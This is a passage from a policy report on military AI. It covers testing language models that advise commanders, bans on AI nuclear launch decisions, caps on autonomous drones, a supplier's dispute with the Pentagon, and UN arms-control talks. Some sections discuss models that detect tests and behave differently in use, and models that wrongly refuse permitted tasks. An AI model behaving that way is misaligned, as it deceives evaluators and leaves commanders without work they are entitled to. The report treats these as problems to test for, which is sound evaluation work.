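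Apollo specialises in this kind of testing and so has an interest in it, but Pistillo and Stix are candid about its limits in the memorandum. They compare the evaluations to a background check, which can turn up reasons to distrust a model but can't prove that it is reliable. They leave the agencies to set the pass marks. The evaluations also test for scheming, which is a different danger from the one in the crisis games. A model that openly recommends a nuclear threat isn't scheming, so it could pass all of these evaluations and still give terrible advice.

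### What a military should measure before buying

If the Army wants a language model to draft options for a regional commander, it should test the complete product, including the standing instructions, the documents the model can search and any tools it can use. Jensen and colleagues (2026) warn that all of these can change a model's behaviour, and Touchent's result shows that one added sentence may be enough. The Army should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes any of them.

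The testers need far more than five runs of each question. If a model never recommends a nuclear threat in five runs, its true rate could still be as high as 45%. As with the drone's false alarms, showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 runs without a single such recommendation. Running all 76 of the 2026 benchmark's escalation scenarios 299 times would take about 22,700 answers, which is feasible because each model in that study gave more than twice as many. The Army would also need to test many different crises, just as the drone's testers need many different tractors.

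Testers should present each crisis in several versions: with and without a deadline, with different countries, in different wording and in every language the staff will use. The options should include moderate steps and a request for more information, and in some runs the model should write its answer freely. Besides the average, testers should report the result for the worst version and list the most severe recommendations separately, so that hundreds of small steps can't outweigh or hide a recommendation for a nuclear strike.

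A test that counted only forceful advice against a model would favour one that always recommends doing nothing. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, partly because they learned that it would hold back. Payne's rules exaggerate the disadvantages of restraint, but a real commander could also lose a war by following timid advice. Before the test, the Army should decide which recommendations would be unacceptably forceful or unacceptably timid in each crisis. Serving officers should answer the same questions, some of them twice, so that the Army knows how often people give unacceptable or inconsistent advice.

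The commander's decision matters most in the end, so testers should have some staff teams work through a crisis with the model and others without it, then compare the plans they submit. If officers tend to accept the model's suggestions, as people did in several of the experiments on automation bias, a small rise in forceful advice could produce a large rise in forceful plans. The model's occasional wild answers may do little harm if officers treat it as one of many sources of advice.

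The Army could reduce the chance that the model detects a test by hiding test crises among routine staff work, in the same format and with as many irrelevant reports. It could also present each crisis to the model once as an exercise and once as a real event, on a system with no connection to actual forces. A large difference between the two responses would be a reason not to buy the model, even if both were acceptable. After the purchase, the Army should log the model's advice in exercises and operations and compare it with the test results, because a model that detected the tests may behave differently in use.

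## What limits on AI could keep a conflict from escalating?

Test scores can't show what a language model will advise in a real crisis, so several proposals would forbid certain uses of AI regardless of how a system scores. They range from a ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons to limits on how long a drone may search for targets. The most dependable limits are those that a clock, a lock or a short separate program can enforce without having to recognise or judge anything. Limits on AI advice are the hardest to enforce, because software can influence a decision even when a person formally makes it.

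### The decision to launch a nuclear weapon

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement, with no way to check that either country kept to it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues recount that by 2023 the United States, Britain and France had made their own declarations on AI and nuclear weapons and urged China and Russia to follow. The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI in December 2024 and a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control a year later. Several nuclear-armed states, including the United States and Russia, voted against the later resolution.

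The Senate committee's draft of June 2026 would write into American law a ban on using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association. Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023, and the committee's Republican majority accepted the new clause.

It is unclear whether the clause survived the negotiations with the House. The Senate Armed Services Committee did not mention the clause when announcing the agreed bill on 8 December. The bill's procurement and testing titles do not contain it either, but Congress usually puts rules on nuclear forces in a later title.

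An inspector with full access could check compliance with a rule that a person must authorise every launch order, without testing any AI model. The inspector would trace every route by which an order can reach a missile crew and confirm that none bypasses human authorisation. Engineers could then feed the most alarming possible warning into the system, with nobody at the controls, and confirm that no order went out. Rival governments don't have this access, so they would have to take the result on trust.

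Some strategists object that automatic retaliation would strengthen deterrence. They argue that an enemy might strike first if it hoped to kill the president and cut communications before anyone could respond, and that a machine that would retaliate anyway removes this temptation. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call this view "extremely dangerous", because a misclassification or an enemy's manipulation could start a nuclear war. The benefit is also small for any country with missile submarines at sea, because their crews can already retaliate after a surprise attack and don't have to act within minutes.

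### Advice and early warning

A ban on AI making nuclear launch decisions covers only the last step in a long chain. Before a president decides, satellites detect the heat of a rocket, software checks whether it is a missile, radars track it, officers assess the warning, and advisers present options. In 2022 the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for any nuclear launch, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that the commitment did not mention AI systems that give advice.

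In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he doubted that the United States would start a war with only five. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning. The Soviet Union would have complied with a ban on machine launch decisions, because people held the authority to launch, but its safety still depended on Petrov doubting the warning.

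A rough calculation shows how misleading such a warning can be. Suppose an AI early-warning system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in 100,000. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is

(0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.0001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.09

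So about 91% of alarms are false. A president who has heard that the system is "99% accurate" and has a few minutes to decide may assume that an alarm is probably real.

A real attack is more likely in a severe crisis. If the daily chance rises to one in 1,000, the same alarm is correct about 91% of the time. But a crisis also brings unusual military activity, and the system's developers may have had no examples of it. If this makes false alarms ten times as frequent, the alarm is correct only about half the time.

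Wider bans would cover these earlier steps. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill on 2 June 2026 to keep AI out of nuclear targeting. The Senate committee's draft does not do this. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would either ban AI advice on nuclear strategy or set tight limits that specify in technical detail what is allowed.

It would be much harder to check compliance with these bans, because an adviser could consult a chatbot without a launch code and without telling the president. Investigators would need records of every program that the nuclear staff used. A targeting ban might also miss conventional weapons that make a nuclear war more likely. For example, software could track an enemy's mobile nuclear missiles so that conventional bombs can destroy them. This software selects no targets for nuclear weapons, but the enemy might fire the missiles before losing them.

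The best objection to a complete ban is that software already helps to prevent mistakes. For example, a program that distinguishes rocket exhaust from sunlight makes false alarms less likely. It would be better to let AI process sensor data but require a different type of sensor, such as a radar, to confirm any alarm before it reaches the president. Officers would see the underlying data as well as the model's conclusion. The rules would also bar language models from recommending a nuclear response, because models in crisis simulations often changed their advice when researchers repeated the question. Inspectors could check compliance with the confirmation rule by reviewing logs of exercises and real alarms.

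### Orders to soldiers

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also want to ban "AI generals", meaning AI systems that issue battlefield orders to human soldiers. Some military writers call this "minotaur warfare", after the mythical creature with a bull's head and a human body. The ban would apply whether the AI gave orders in ordinary language or through a control platform.

Language models can invent facts, enemies can manipulate them, and people tend to trust them too much because they sound fluent. In a chain of command, officers may hesitate to challenge a plan when nobody can explain the reasoning behind it, and no court can punish software for an unlawful order. Simmons-Edler and colleagues credit Britain's 2024 guidance with setting red lines against delegating specific decisions to autonomous systems, but note that it leaves open how to define limits related to escalation.

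A ban on AI giving orders to soldiers would have to define an order, which is hard. Software that routes a supply lorry around a broken bridge directs a soldier's movements, as does software that sends an infantry company across a ceasefire line, but banning the route planner would do nothing to prevent escalation. The ban would also achieve little if an officer could comply by pressing "send" without reading the message.

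A workable ban could prevent AI from issuing orders to use force, cross a border or ceasefire line, or move towards the enemy. A named officer would have to issue each order and could change or reject the software's draft. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes design features that inspectors could look for. Staff should be able to see which model, data and rules produced a recommendation, and to reject it without halting the rest of the work. The system should automatically send ambiguous cases to a more senior person. The paper is conceptual and contains no experiments, so it offers no evidence of how well such a design would work in battle.

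Inspectors could also read the order log. If an officer approved 200 of the software's draft orders in an hour, an average of 18 seconds each, and changed none of them, the software was probably effectively in command. Planting errors in the drafts, as proposed for testing the drone's operators, would show whether the officer was reading them.

Delaying an order that could widen a war is often useful, because it gives the other side time to explain or correct a mistake. Supporters of faster command can argue that an army whose software gives orders directly will outmanoeuvre one that waits for human approval. This may be true for routine movements, which the narrower ban would not cover.

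### Warning shots at a border

Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that an AI-enabled weapon patrolling a border could misread warning shots as an attack and fire back. A simple rule against returning fire without human approval would prevent this.

Suppose an armed robot guards a disputed border and its sensors pick up 20 loud events a day, including hunters' gunshots, backfiring engines and warning shots. If its model mistakes one in 1,000 for an attack and the robot fires back automatically, it will shoot by mistake about once every 50 days. If the neighbouring country has an identical robot, one of the two will do so about every 25 days. The other robot will then correctly detect gunfire and shoot back, starting a firefight.

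Now suppose only one of the countries requires human approval. Its robot no longer starts firefights, so mistaken shooting falls to once every 50 days. When the neighbour's robot makes a mistake, no machine fires back, and officers on both sides have time to telephone each other. A country would therefore benefit from this limit even if its rival refused to adopt it.

Waiting is also less risky for a robot than for a soldier. Soldiers under fire may have to shoot back to survive, but an army whose robot waits risks only the robot. The argument is weaker if soldiers or villagers are nearby and the robot could protect them. Soldiers would keep their own right to defend themselves, and a robot at a fixed border post can have a buried cable, which an enemy can't jam by radio. The hardest case is a mobile robot in a village with no soldiers, and an army that expects attacks there should send people.

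Testers can play recorded gunfire to the robot, both with its link to the operator connected and with it cut, and check that it never fires without the operator's approval. ARI's proposed minimum window of five seconds would be a weaker protection if the weapon could fire when the time ran out without a reply. At a border, the robot should not fire if the operator doesn't reply.

### Caps on the armour-hunting drone

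Other limits restrict how much a weapon can do before a person has to make a new decision. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, would have states limit the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. It says states should also confine these weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects. Read literally, that would rule out attacks aimed at soldiers. The draft also says a weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without a person, including by learning during the mission. It gives no figures for these limits, and the group had agreed the wording only provisionally.

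For the armour-hunting drone, the caps might look like this. The settings are invented.

| Cap | Setting | What enforces it | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | A box 4 km by 3 km, at least 2 km from any border | Navigation system | False satellite signals |
| Duration | 30 minutes, after which the drone disarms itself | Clock | A faulty disarming mechanism |
| Target type | Armoured vehicles only | Recognition model | Any recognition error |
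| Engagements | 20 drones for each approval | Permits issued at launch | An officer who keeps approving more |

The time cap limits how many civilian vehicles the drone encounters. If 200 an hour drive through the box and the drone wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it has a 10% chance of flagging at least one in 30 minutes and a 70% chance in six hours. The army also needs a reliability threshold, because with a false-alarm rate of 5%, the drone would almost certainly flag a civilian vehicle within the half hour.

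Flight time also affects the area cap. Suppose the enemy jams satellite navigation and the drone's backup system drifts by 1% of the distance flown. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone could be 500 metres off course after 30 minutes, so a 2-kilometre buffer from the border leaves a comfortable margin. After six hours, it could be 6 kilometres off course and over the neighbouring country.

A cap on engagements has to apply to the whole group because each drone can attack only once. Jammed drones can't share how many targets they have hit, so the army should enforce the cap before launch. With the error rates and traffic on the example certificate, about 6% of flagged vehicles are civilian, so 20 attacks would hit about one civilian vehicle on average. If all the drones shared an unexpected error, they could hit as many as 20. Without a cap, a thousand drones could repeat the same mistake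 before anyone noticed, and the enemy would find it much harder to believe that the attack was an accident.

Where an autonomous weapon is allowed to search matters as much as the size of the area. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged a radar at Armavir that was part of Russia's early-warning network for nuclear attack. People chose that target, but a weapon searching for radars on its own could make the same strike without anyone intending it. Planners could prevent this by excluding early-warning sites, nuclear bases and national command posts from every area where such weapons are allowed to search.

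Caps on how long a drone stays armed can waste weapons, and commanders may object to them for that reason. With a 30-minute cap, a tank could arrive in the 31st minute, just after the drone has disarmed itself. This waste is acceptable if the drone is cheap, because the army can launch another, and the officer who approves it will have newer information about the traffic and the fighting.

The UN draft and the Senate committee's text differ on what should happen when the enemy jams the drone's radio link. The UN draft would accept a weapon that destroys or deactivates itself, even if nobody can recall it, so the drone's timer would probably satisfy it. The Senate committee's rules on termination and manual control would probably prohibit a drone that has lost radio contact.

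### Limits outside the model

How far anyone can trust these caps depends on where engineers put them. They could write a separate program of a few hundred lines to control the warhead's arming switch. Before the drone dives, the program checks the drone's position, the time and the permit, and closes the switch only if all three are in order. Even if the recognition model gives a bus a score of 0.99, it cannot arm the warhead outside the box. Because the program is so short, testers can read every line and may be able to prove mathematically that the switch stays open outside the box, as long as the position reading is correct.

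Alternatively, the engineers could train the drone's own model to respect the box. They would run thousands of simulated missions and penalise the model for every attack outside it. The model would attack outside the box less often, but nobody could read the rule it had learned. If most of the boxes in training ended at a road or river, the model might have learned to stop at those, and it could then fly across the boundary on open steppe.

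The trained limit also needs much more testing than the separate program. To test for a maximum of one violation in 1,000 missions, testers again need 2,995 missions without a violation in each condition, and must repeat them after retraining. They need to recheck the separate program only if it or the parts connected to it change.

A separate program can still fail if its information is wrong. An enemy who broadcasts false satellite signals could make the drone calculate a position inside the box when it is actually over a village. The program should therefore compare the satellite position with the drone's motion sensors and disarm the warhead if they disagree. Officers can also loosen the settings under pressure, so each change should require a second person's approval and leave a record.

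The difference matters more for language models, because many of their restrictions come from training or from instructions in the prompt. In one crisis game, adding a single sentence about which language to reason in more than doubled how often a model launched. Wei and Shu argue that red lines and approval rules should be in layers of software that the state controls, between the model and any action, and not solely in a supplier's prompts or hidden safety systems. The state could then replace the model without changing the rules.

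A headquarters can make sure that a language model has no connection to the systems that fire weapons, but it can't write a short program that recognises bad advice. A filter might block every message containing the word "nuclear" but pass a persuasive memo in favour of "option 7", even if that option is a nuclear strike. To guard against bad advice, the military has to rely on testing the model and on officers willing to disagree with it.

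### When five seconds is too long

Missile defence is the strongest practical argument against requiring human approval. Suppose a warship's radar first detects a low-flying missile 25 kilometres away. The missile would arrive in about 83 seconds at 300 metres a second, or about 28 seconds at 900. If eight of the faster missiles arrived together, a crew that spent five seconds on each would need 40 seconds, and some missiles would hit the ship before anyone had considered them.

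This is why ARI's five-second rule exempts time-critical defences. Missile defence also carries less risk of escalation than most uses of force, because the weapon protects a small area for a short time and a correct interception kills nobody. A person can still decide when to switch on the automatic mode, even if there is no time to approve each shot.

In 2003, a Patriot system shot down a British Tornado after classifying it as a missile. Any exemption for missile defence should therefore depend on features that a separate program can measure, such as speed and flight path, and should cover only objects heading for the defended area. Fast aircraft can still resemble missiles, so testers should fly friendly and civilian aircraft past the system, with its warheads disabled, and count how often it would have fired.

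The exemption should also cover only shooting down the incoming missile. Software that then automatically attacked the ship that launched it would be counterattacking before governments had time to find out whether the ship's commander had fired by mistake or without orders. If commanders could waive ARI's rule for other weapons whenever a mission was urgent, they might do so most in a crisis, when hasty decisions are most dangerous.

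### Limits set by the supplier

In 2026 Anthropic tried to impose limits that the American military had not chosen. The company, which had a prototype contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, barred the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026). Anthropic refused to remove its restrictions, and in March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a risk to the national security supply chain.

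Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued AI is not yet reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons. This position is narrower than a moral objection to such weapons, because better test results could resolve it. Anthropic and the Pentagon could in principle have agreed on a maximum error rate and an independent test, but their public dispute was about who has the authority to decide.

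The Pentagon's case is serious. Elected governments are accountable for how a country fights, while a company's managers answer to its owners. A supplier could also change its terms in the middle of a war. Wei and Shu list several ways a company could influence military decisions: it can build refusals into a model, change the model in an update, threaten to withdraw it, or withhold the information needed to work out why it refused. Forces that had built their planning around one model would find this pressure hard to resist.

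On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, ruled that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She struck down one of two designations that Hegseth had made under different laws. She also blocked a government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that military contractors stop doing business with it. The Pentagon remained free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

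On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found that Hegseth had acted reasonably and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering options, including asking the full court to review the ruling. The courts reached opposite conclusions about the two designations, and neither set a standard for how reliable an AI-enabled weapon must be.

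Katsas's concern is reasonable for limits that exist only in a model's training. If a headquarters sends a model 2,000 legitimate requests a day and it wrongly refuses one in 500, staff will face four wrongful refusals a day. They can easily rephrase a request for a summary, but a refusal during an attack could be dangerous. A military should therefore measure how often a model refuses permitted tasks as well as how often it performs forbidden ones. A limit in a separate program would be less likely to surprise commanders, because they would know in advance what it blocked.

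The supplier's limit was also narrower than it may have seemed. Claude was reportedly used inside the Maven Smart System during the war on Iran, in which people approved the strikes. A ban on autonomous weapons does not cover software that helps people choose targets, just as a ban on AI making nuclear launch decisions does not cover AI advice on them. One company's limit also does not bind other suppliers. In June, according to Basumallik and colleagues, a presidential memorandum required the Pentagon to revise its buying procedures so that it could quickly adopt advanced models from multiple companies. Any one company's refusal matters less as the military gains more models to switch between.

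Wei and Shu propose that the state own the limits and treat each company's model as a replaceable part. That would prevent a supplier from interrupting an operation, but the state could remove the limits as easily as it set them. "Lawful use" is a weak substitute, because the law of war sets no maximum error rate for a targeting model. If the Pentagon wants companies to leave these decisions to the government, it should commit publicly to limits of its own, and Congress should put the most important ones into law. Companies could still refuse work they considered unsafe.

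## Could states agree on common standards and check compliance?

States could probably agree on how to test AI-enabled weapons long before they agreed on an acceptable failure rate. A rival government could watch some of the tests, but it would struggle to find out what software a drone carried in a war. In 2026, UN talks came close to recommending that autonomous weapons should be reliable, but dropped the word "reliable". The year's main conference ended without a promise to negotiate a treaty.

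### A convention that any member can block

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has 128 member states and provides a framework for separate protocols on particular weapons, including the mine protocol with its numerical failure rates. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2014, as Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* recounts. Between 2024 and 2026, a group of governmental experts spent 30 days in formal meetings drafting elements of a possible agreement.

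Members decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal, and a text can go only as far as the least willing member will accept. According to CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots*, India, Israel, Russia and the United States have persistently used this power to prevent progress. But the states with the most advanced weapons would probably leave a forum where others could outvote them, and a text that they had all accepted would cover the drones that matter most.

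### How "reliable" disappeared

The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS recommended testing, including realistic simulations of how forces would use a weapon, but didn't specify what the tests had to show. The draft report that the group's chair circulated in July 2026 went further. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes paragraphs 38 and 39 of that report, which covered legal reviews and testing in "realistic and variable operational environments". The functions that identify, select and engage targets were to be "adequately predictable and reliable", and the system was to be traceable and explainable.

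These terms had appeared in earlier texts. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots welcomed their return on 2 September, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the talks. Even so, the paragraph on testing described what states "should" do, not what they must do, and it used the word "adequately" instead of specifying a failure rate.

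Several governments objected. Russia said that nobody had defined the terms, and offered to work on definitions. Türkiye argued that no complex system can guarantee absolute predictability, especially one that learns. The United States said the law of war contains no general duty to understand a weapon, so the text should link testing to the existing rules on attacks. It proposed that states test "to assess the reliability" of a weapon, including its targeting functions. That wording would have tied reliability directly to trials, but an army could have complied by measuring a high false-alarm rate and using the weapon anyway.

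Pakistan gave the clearest defence of the four terms. It argued that a commander can judge an attack in advance only if the weapon's behaviour can be anticipated (predictability) and the weapon then behaves that way consistently (reliability). After an attack, investigators need traceability and explainability to establish who was responsible. According to the United Nations transcript, Ukraine said that any responsible user would want a reliable and predictable system, and called the wording "ordinary common sense". Ukraine's support is notable because it depends on AI-enabled drones and would suffer more than most countries from rules that made them useless.

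On 3 September the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a compromise that dropped "explainable" and put "adequately" back before "reliable". The United States and Israel still preferred to delete the whole clause. According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, Switzerland asked how an army could estimate harm to civilians if it couldn't predict what its weapon would do.

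The group adopted its final report by consensus on 5 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that all four terms were removed, along with references to design and development, but does not list testing among the cuts. The chair later told a preparatory meeting that the report still contained measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, based on a requirement that the weapon's effects can be understood (United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). A recommendation to test may therefore have survived, but without the word that specified what a weapon should demonstrate.

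Russia was right that the terms were undefined. Britain, which wanted to keep most of them, also pointed out that they have no distinct legal meaning. States could still define "reliable" by setting a reliability threshold, but choosing the figure would be difficult.

The delegates also disagreed about simulation. The chair explained that the drafts had moved towards simulations so that nobody would treat a battlefield as a testing ground. This is a sensible fear, but states can also test weapons on a range. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI*, warns that relying only on simulation could lead to "catastrophic oversights", and calls for physical test ranges and evaluation methods that countries develop together.

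### Agreement on "human control", but not on its meaning

The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The adopted report still affirms that control and human judgement are necessary, but the governments that accepted it interpret those words differently. According to the United Nations transcript of the final day, Türkiye said the wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct control. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control matters but that each state should choose its form. The ICRC continues to ask for "meaningful human control". Governments that disagree about whether a jammed drone is under human control could still accept the September wording.

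Removing "reliable" and "predictable" made this ambiguity worse. Stop Killer Robots had argued that meaningful control requires users to understand how a weapon functions and to limit its effects, and testers can measure at least part of that. They can ask officers to forecast how many vehicles the drone will flag in a given area, then fly it and compare the results. Whichever adjective is used to describe control, if the forecasts are badly wrong, the officers don't have the understanding their judgement depends on.

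### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The CCW's members met in Geneva in November 2026 for their Seventh Review Conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push for a binding protocol. JURIST reported that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the talks in detail from the treaty supporters' side. The main proposal was to negotiate a protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By Thursday, delegates had bracketed the proposal's main provisions and offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday somebody suggested a "framework protocol", but hardly anyone seemed to know what that meant. At about two on Saturday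 morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts, and by half past three they had been removed.

The members agreed instead that the expert group would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They will decide later whether it should be binding. The mandate does not specify what the instrument should contain, so the instrument may not include any rule on testing.

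The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. At the preparatory meeting, it had said it saw no convincing case for extra restrictions and that the weapons could reduce the harm done in war. The law of war does apply to every weapon, but it sets no maximum failure rate. An accurate drone could spare civilians, though only tests can show whether a drone is accurate. A government that defends these weapons as accurate has a particularly weak reason to resist measuring their accuracy.

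Supporters of a treaty replied that governments had not written the existing law with automated targeting decisions in mind. Austria had warned in September that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Switzerland's ambassador, Julien Thöni, who presided, called the result a "significant step forward", since the consensus rule had made a treaty mandate impossible. The new mandate gives experts two years to define "reliable", but any state that opposed the word in September can block it again in 2028.

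### Standards without the CCW

Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose a voluntary consortium to develop technical standards and keep them up to date. A treaty is poorly suited to this job. The mine protocol still contains the failure rates that diplomats chose in 1996, whereas drone crews in Ukraine encounter new camouflage within weeks. A consortium could publish a new edition of its test methods every year, and members would state which edition they had used to test each weapon.

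States could start by pooling photographs of civilian vehicles from dozens of countries. Armies won't share pictures of their newest tanks under camouflage, but pictures of buses reveal very little. The participating states could agree on how to count false alarms and hold back part of the collection so that developers couldn't train on it. Sharing these photographs still carries some risk, because an enemy who knew which tractors a drone had to ignore could disguise a tank as one. The bigger weakness is that the states most willing to take part would probably be those that already test carefully.

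The broader political agreements are less demanding. In 2023 the United States launched the legally non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It calls for governments to test military AI rigorously, within well-defined uses and throughout its life, but sets no thresholds and provides for no inspections. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* refers to training and assistance "previously done" under the declaration and suggests that another forum could take over some of this work.

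More than 60 countries, including the United States, backed the Blueprint for Action at the 2024 Seoul summit of REAIM, a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 participating countries signed the new agreement (CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*). BTW Media reported that neither the United States nor China signed, even though the agreement was non-binding. The United States and Russia have also opposed UN General Assembly resolutions on military AI, one of which urged states to address the technology's "opportunities and challenges" (Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Making an agreement voluntary is evidently not enough to win the support of the largest military powers.

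REAIM has a clear advantage over the CCW talks on autonomous weapons because it covers military AI generally, including software that recommends targets and language models used to advise commanders. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) warned that states may be missing an opportunity to align the two discussions. The same recognition model can guide a drone or help an analyst, so it makes little sense for each forum to develop its own tests for it.

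An alliance could probably act faster than either. NATO members already agree on technical standards for equipment such as ammunition, and in 2021 they adopted principles for AI that include testing within well-defined uses. They could go further and refuse to buy a targeting model from one another without a common set of test results. Manufacturers would then have a commercial reason to comply, and allies with different climates could test each other's weapons. However, such a standard would not bind Russia or China.

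The last alternative is to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. Governments that found the CCW's mine protocol too weak did this in 1997, when they agreed on a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. States can also use the UN General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a text. In 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at a negotiating conference, and the Assembly adopted it by vote within days.

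Such a treaty could contain a strong testing rule, because states opposed to the rule couldn't remove it. But those states could refuse to join, as the remaining producers of cluster munitions have done with the treaty on those weapons. The treaty might still influence the market if its members refused to buy or finance weapons that lacked the required tests. On the evidence of 2026, a usable test method is more likely to come soon from an alliance standard or a consortium, though an outside treaty is more likely to produce a binding one.

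### Two identical drones

Suppose two rival countries agreed that their armour-hunting drones would use only tested models, with a cut-off of at least 0.9. An inspector looking at two drones might be unable to tell which one complied, because they would have the same camera, wings and warhead and differ only in a few numbers in a file. A technician could change those numbers within minutes of the inspector leaving.

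The inspector could ask to see the file, but the owner would have good reason to refuse. With a copy of the model, the rival could test thousands of disguises on a computer until it found one that hid its tanks. Even a list of the training images would reveal which vehicles and landscapes the owner had not prepared for. On the last day of the September talks, Türkiye asked the UN to record that nothing in the report required states to share source code or training data. Russia had earlier objected to a paragraph about each state's own procedures for investigating incidents, calling it interference in internal affairs, so it would probably also object to foreign inspectors.

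Small drones would also be hard to count. Inspectors could count missile silos because there were few of them and they didn't move, but an army can keep thousands of small drones in ordinary lorries and replace their models every few weeks. Uncrewed warships and large aircraft would be much easier to count, and satellites can often photograph them.

### What a rival could still check

Some evidence doesn't require anyone to hand over a model.

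| Evidence | What a rival could learn | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Written test procedures | Which conditions the army says it tests | Whether testers follow the procedures |
| An observed trial | How one version performed that day | Whether the army uses that version in war |
| Sealed logs | Whether anyone changed the records afterwards | Whether the army logged every attack |
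| Physical inspection | Battery size, warhead and arming switch | Whether technicians later changed the parts |

Exchanging procedures is the easiest step. Britain argued in the September talks that voluntarily sharing legal review practices would build international confidence in the standards states apply. Sharing would also help honest governments find gaps in their own tests. But a suspicious rival would learn very little from the procedures alone, since a ministry can write an excellent procedure and ignore it.

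An observed trial would provide much better evidence. The visitors could bring their own buses and tractors, and the host would fly an unarmed drone over them. A display would show only whether the drone would have attacked. If the drone ignored 299 different civilian vehicles, the visitors could conclude with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate was below 1% in those conditions. The host should include a few of its own tanks in plain view to prove that the drone was looking for targets. The host wouldn't have to reveal how well the drone finds camouflaged tanks.

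The host could still cheat by loading a special model for the trial. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software recognised laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on the road.

Visitors could make this kind of cheating harder by choosing drones at random from an operational base and comparing their models' fingerprints, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the model file. If 50 of the 1,000 drones at a base carried different software, a random sample of 50 would have a 93% chance of including at least one of them. But the visitors would need to read the fingerprints in a way the host couldn't falsify, and the result would hold only for the day of the visit.

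Nuclear inspectors have also had to reconcile the need for proof with the need for secrecy. In a project that began in 2007, Britain and Norway developed a device to measure a warhead's radiation, hide the measurements and show only whether the warhead had passed. An equivalent for drones could be a sealed computer. The host would load its model, the visitors would load secret pictures of civilian vehicles, and the computer would display the number of false alarms before erasing everything. Neither side would see the other's files. Both would have to trust the computer, so they should build several identical copies together and set one aside at random to take apart afterwards.

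Sealed logs would be more useful after a disputed attack. Each drone would transmit its records while it had a link, or store them in a part built to survive. Every day the army would calculate a code, or fingerprint, from all the records it held and give it to the rival or a neutral body. The code would reveal nothing about the attacks. If the army later opened the log to investigators, they could recalculate the code and see whether anyone had changed an entry.

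The army could instead leave attacks out of the log from the start. Serial numbers would help to expose this, because a rival that recovered a wreck could ask to see its log entry. If 10% of the drones were missing from the log and the rival recovered 20 wrecks at random, it would have an 88% chance of finding at least one unlogged drone. If only 1% were missing, the chance would be 18%. Jammed drones would leave the biggest gaps, since they can't transmit and often destroy themselves.

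Physical features are the most dependable thing to inspect, but they reveal the least about how well a weapon recognises targets. An inspector can weigh a drone's battery and calculate that the drone can't fly for six hours, which helps check compliance with a cap on flight time, but weighing the battery won't show whether the drone can tell a tank from a combine harvester.

Together, these checks could give a rival reasonable confidence that an army has a serious test programme and that one version of a drone passed. They could not give it much confidence about the software used during a war, when inspections would probably stop. Whether the checks are good enough depends on what a state would gain by cheating. States can tolerate weaker checks on test standards than on nuclear arms, because a drone that secretly failed its tests would often be a worse weapon, while a hidden nuclear missile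 could change the balance of power between two countries.

### The fear of falling behind

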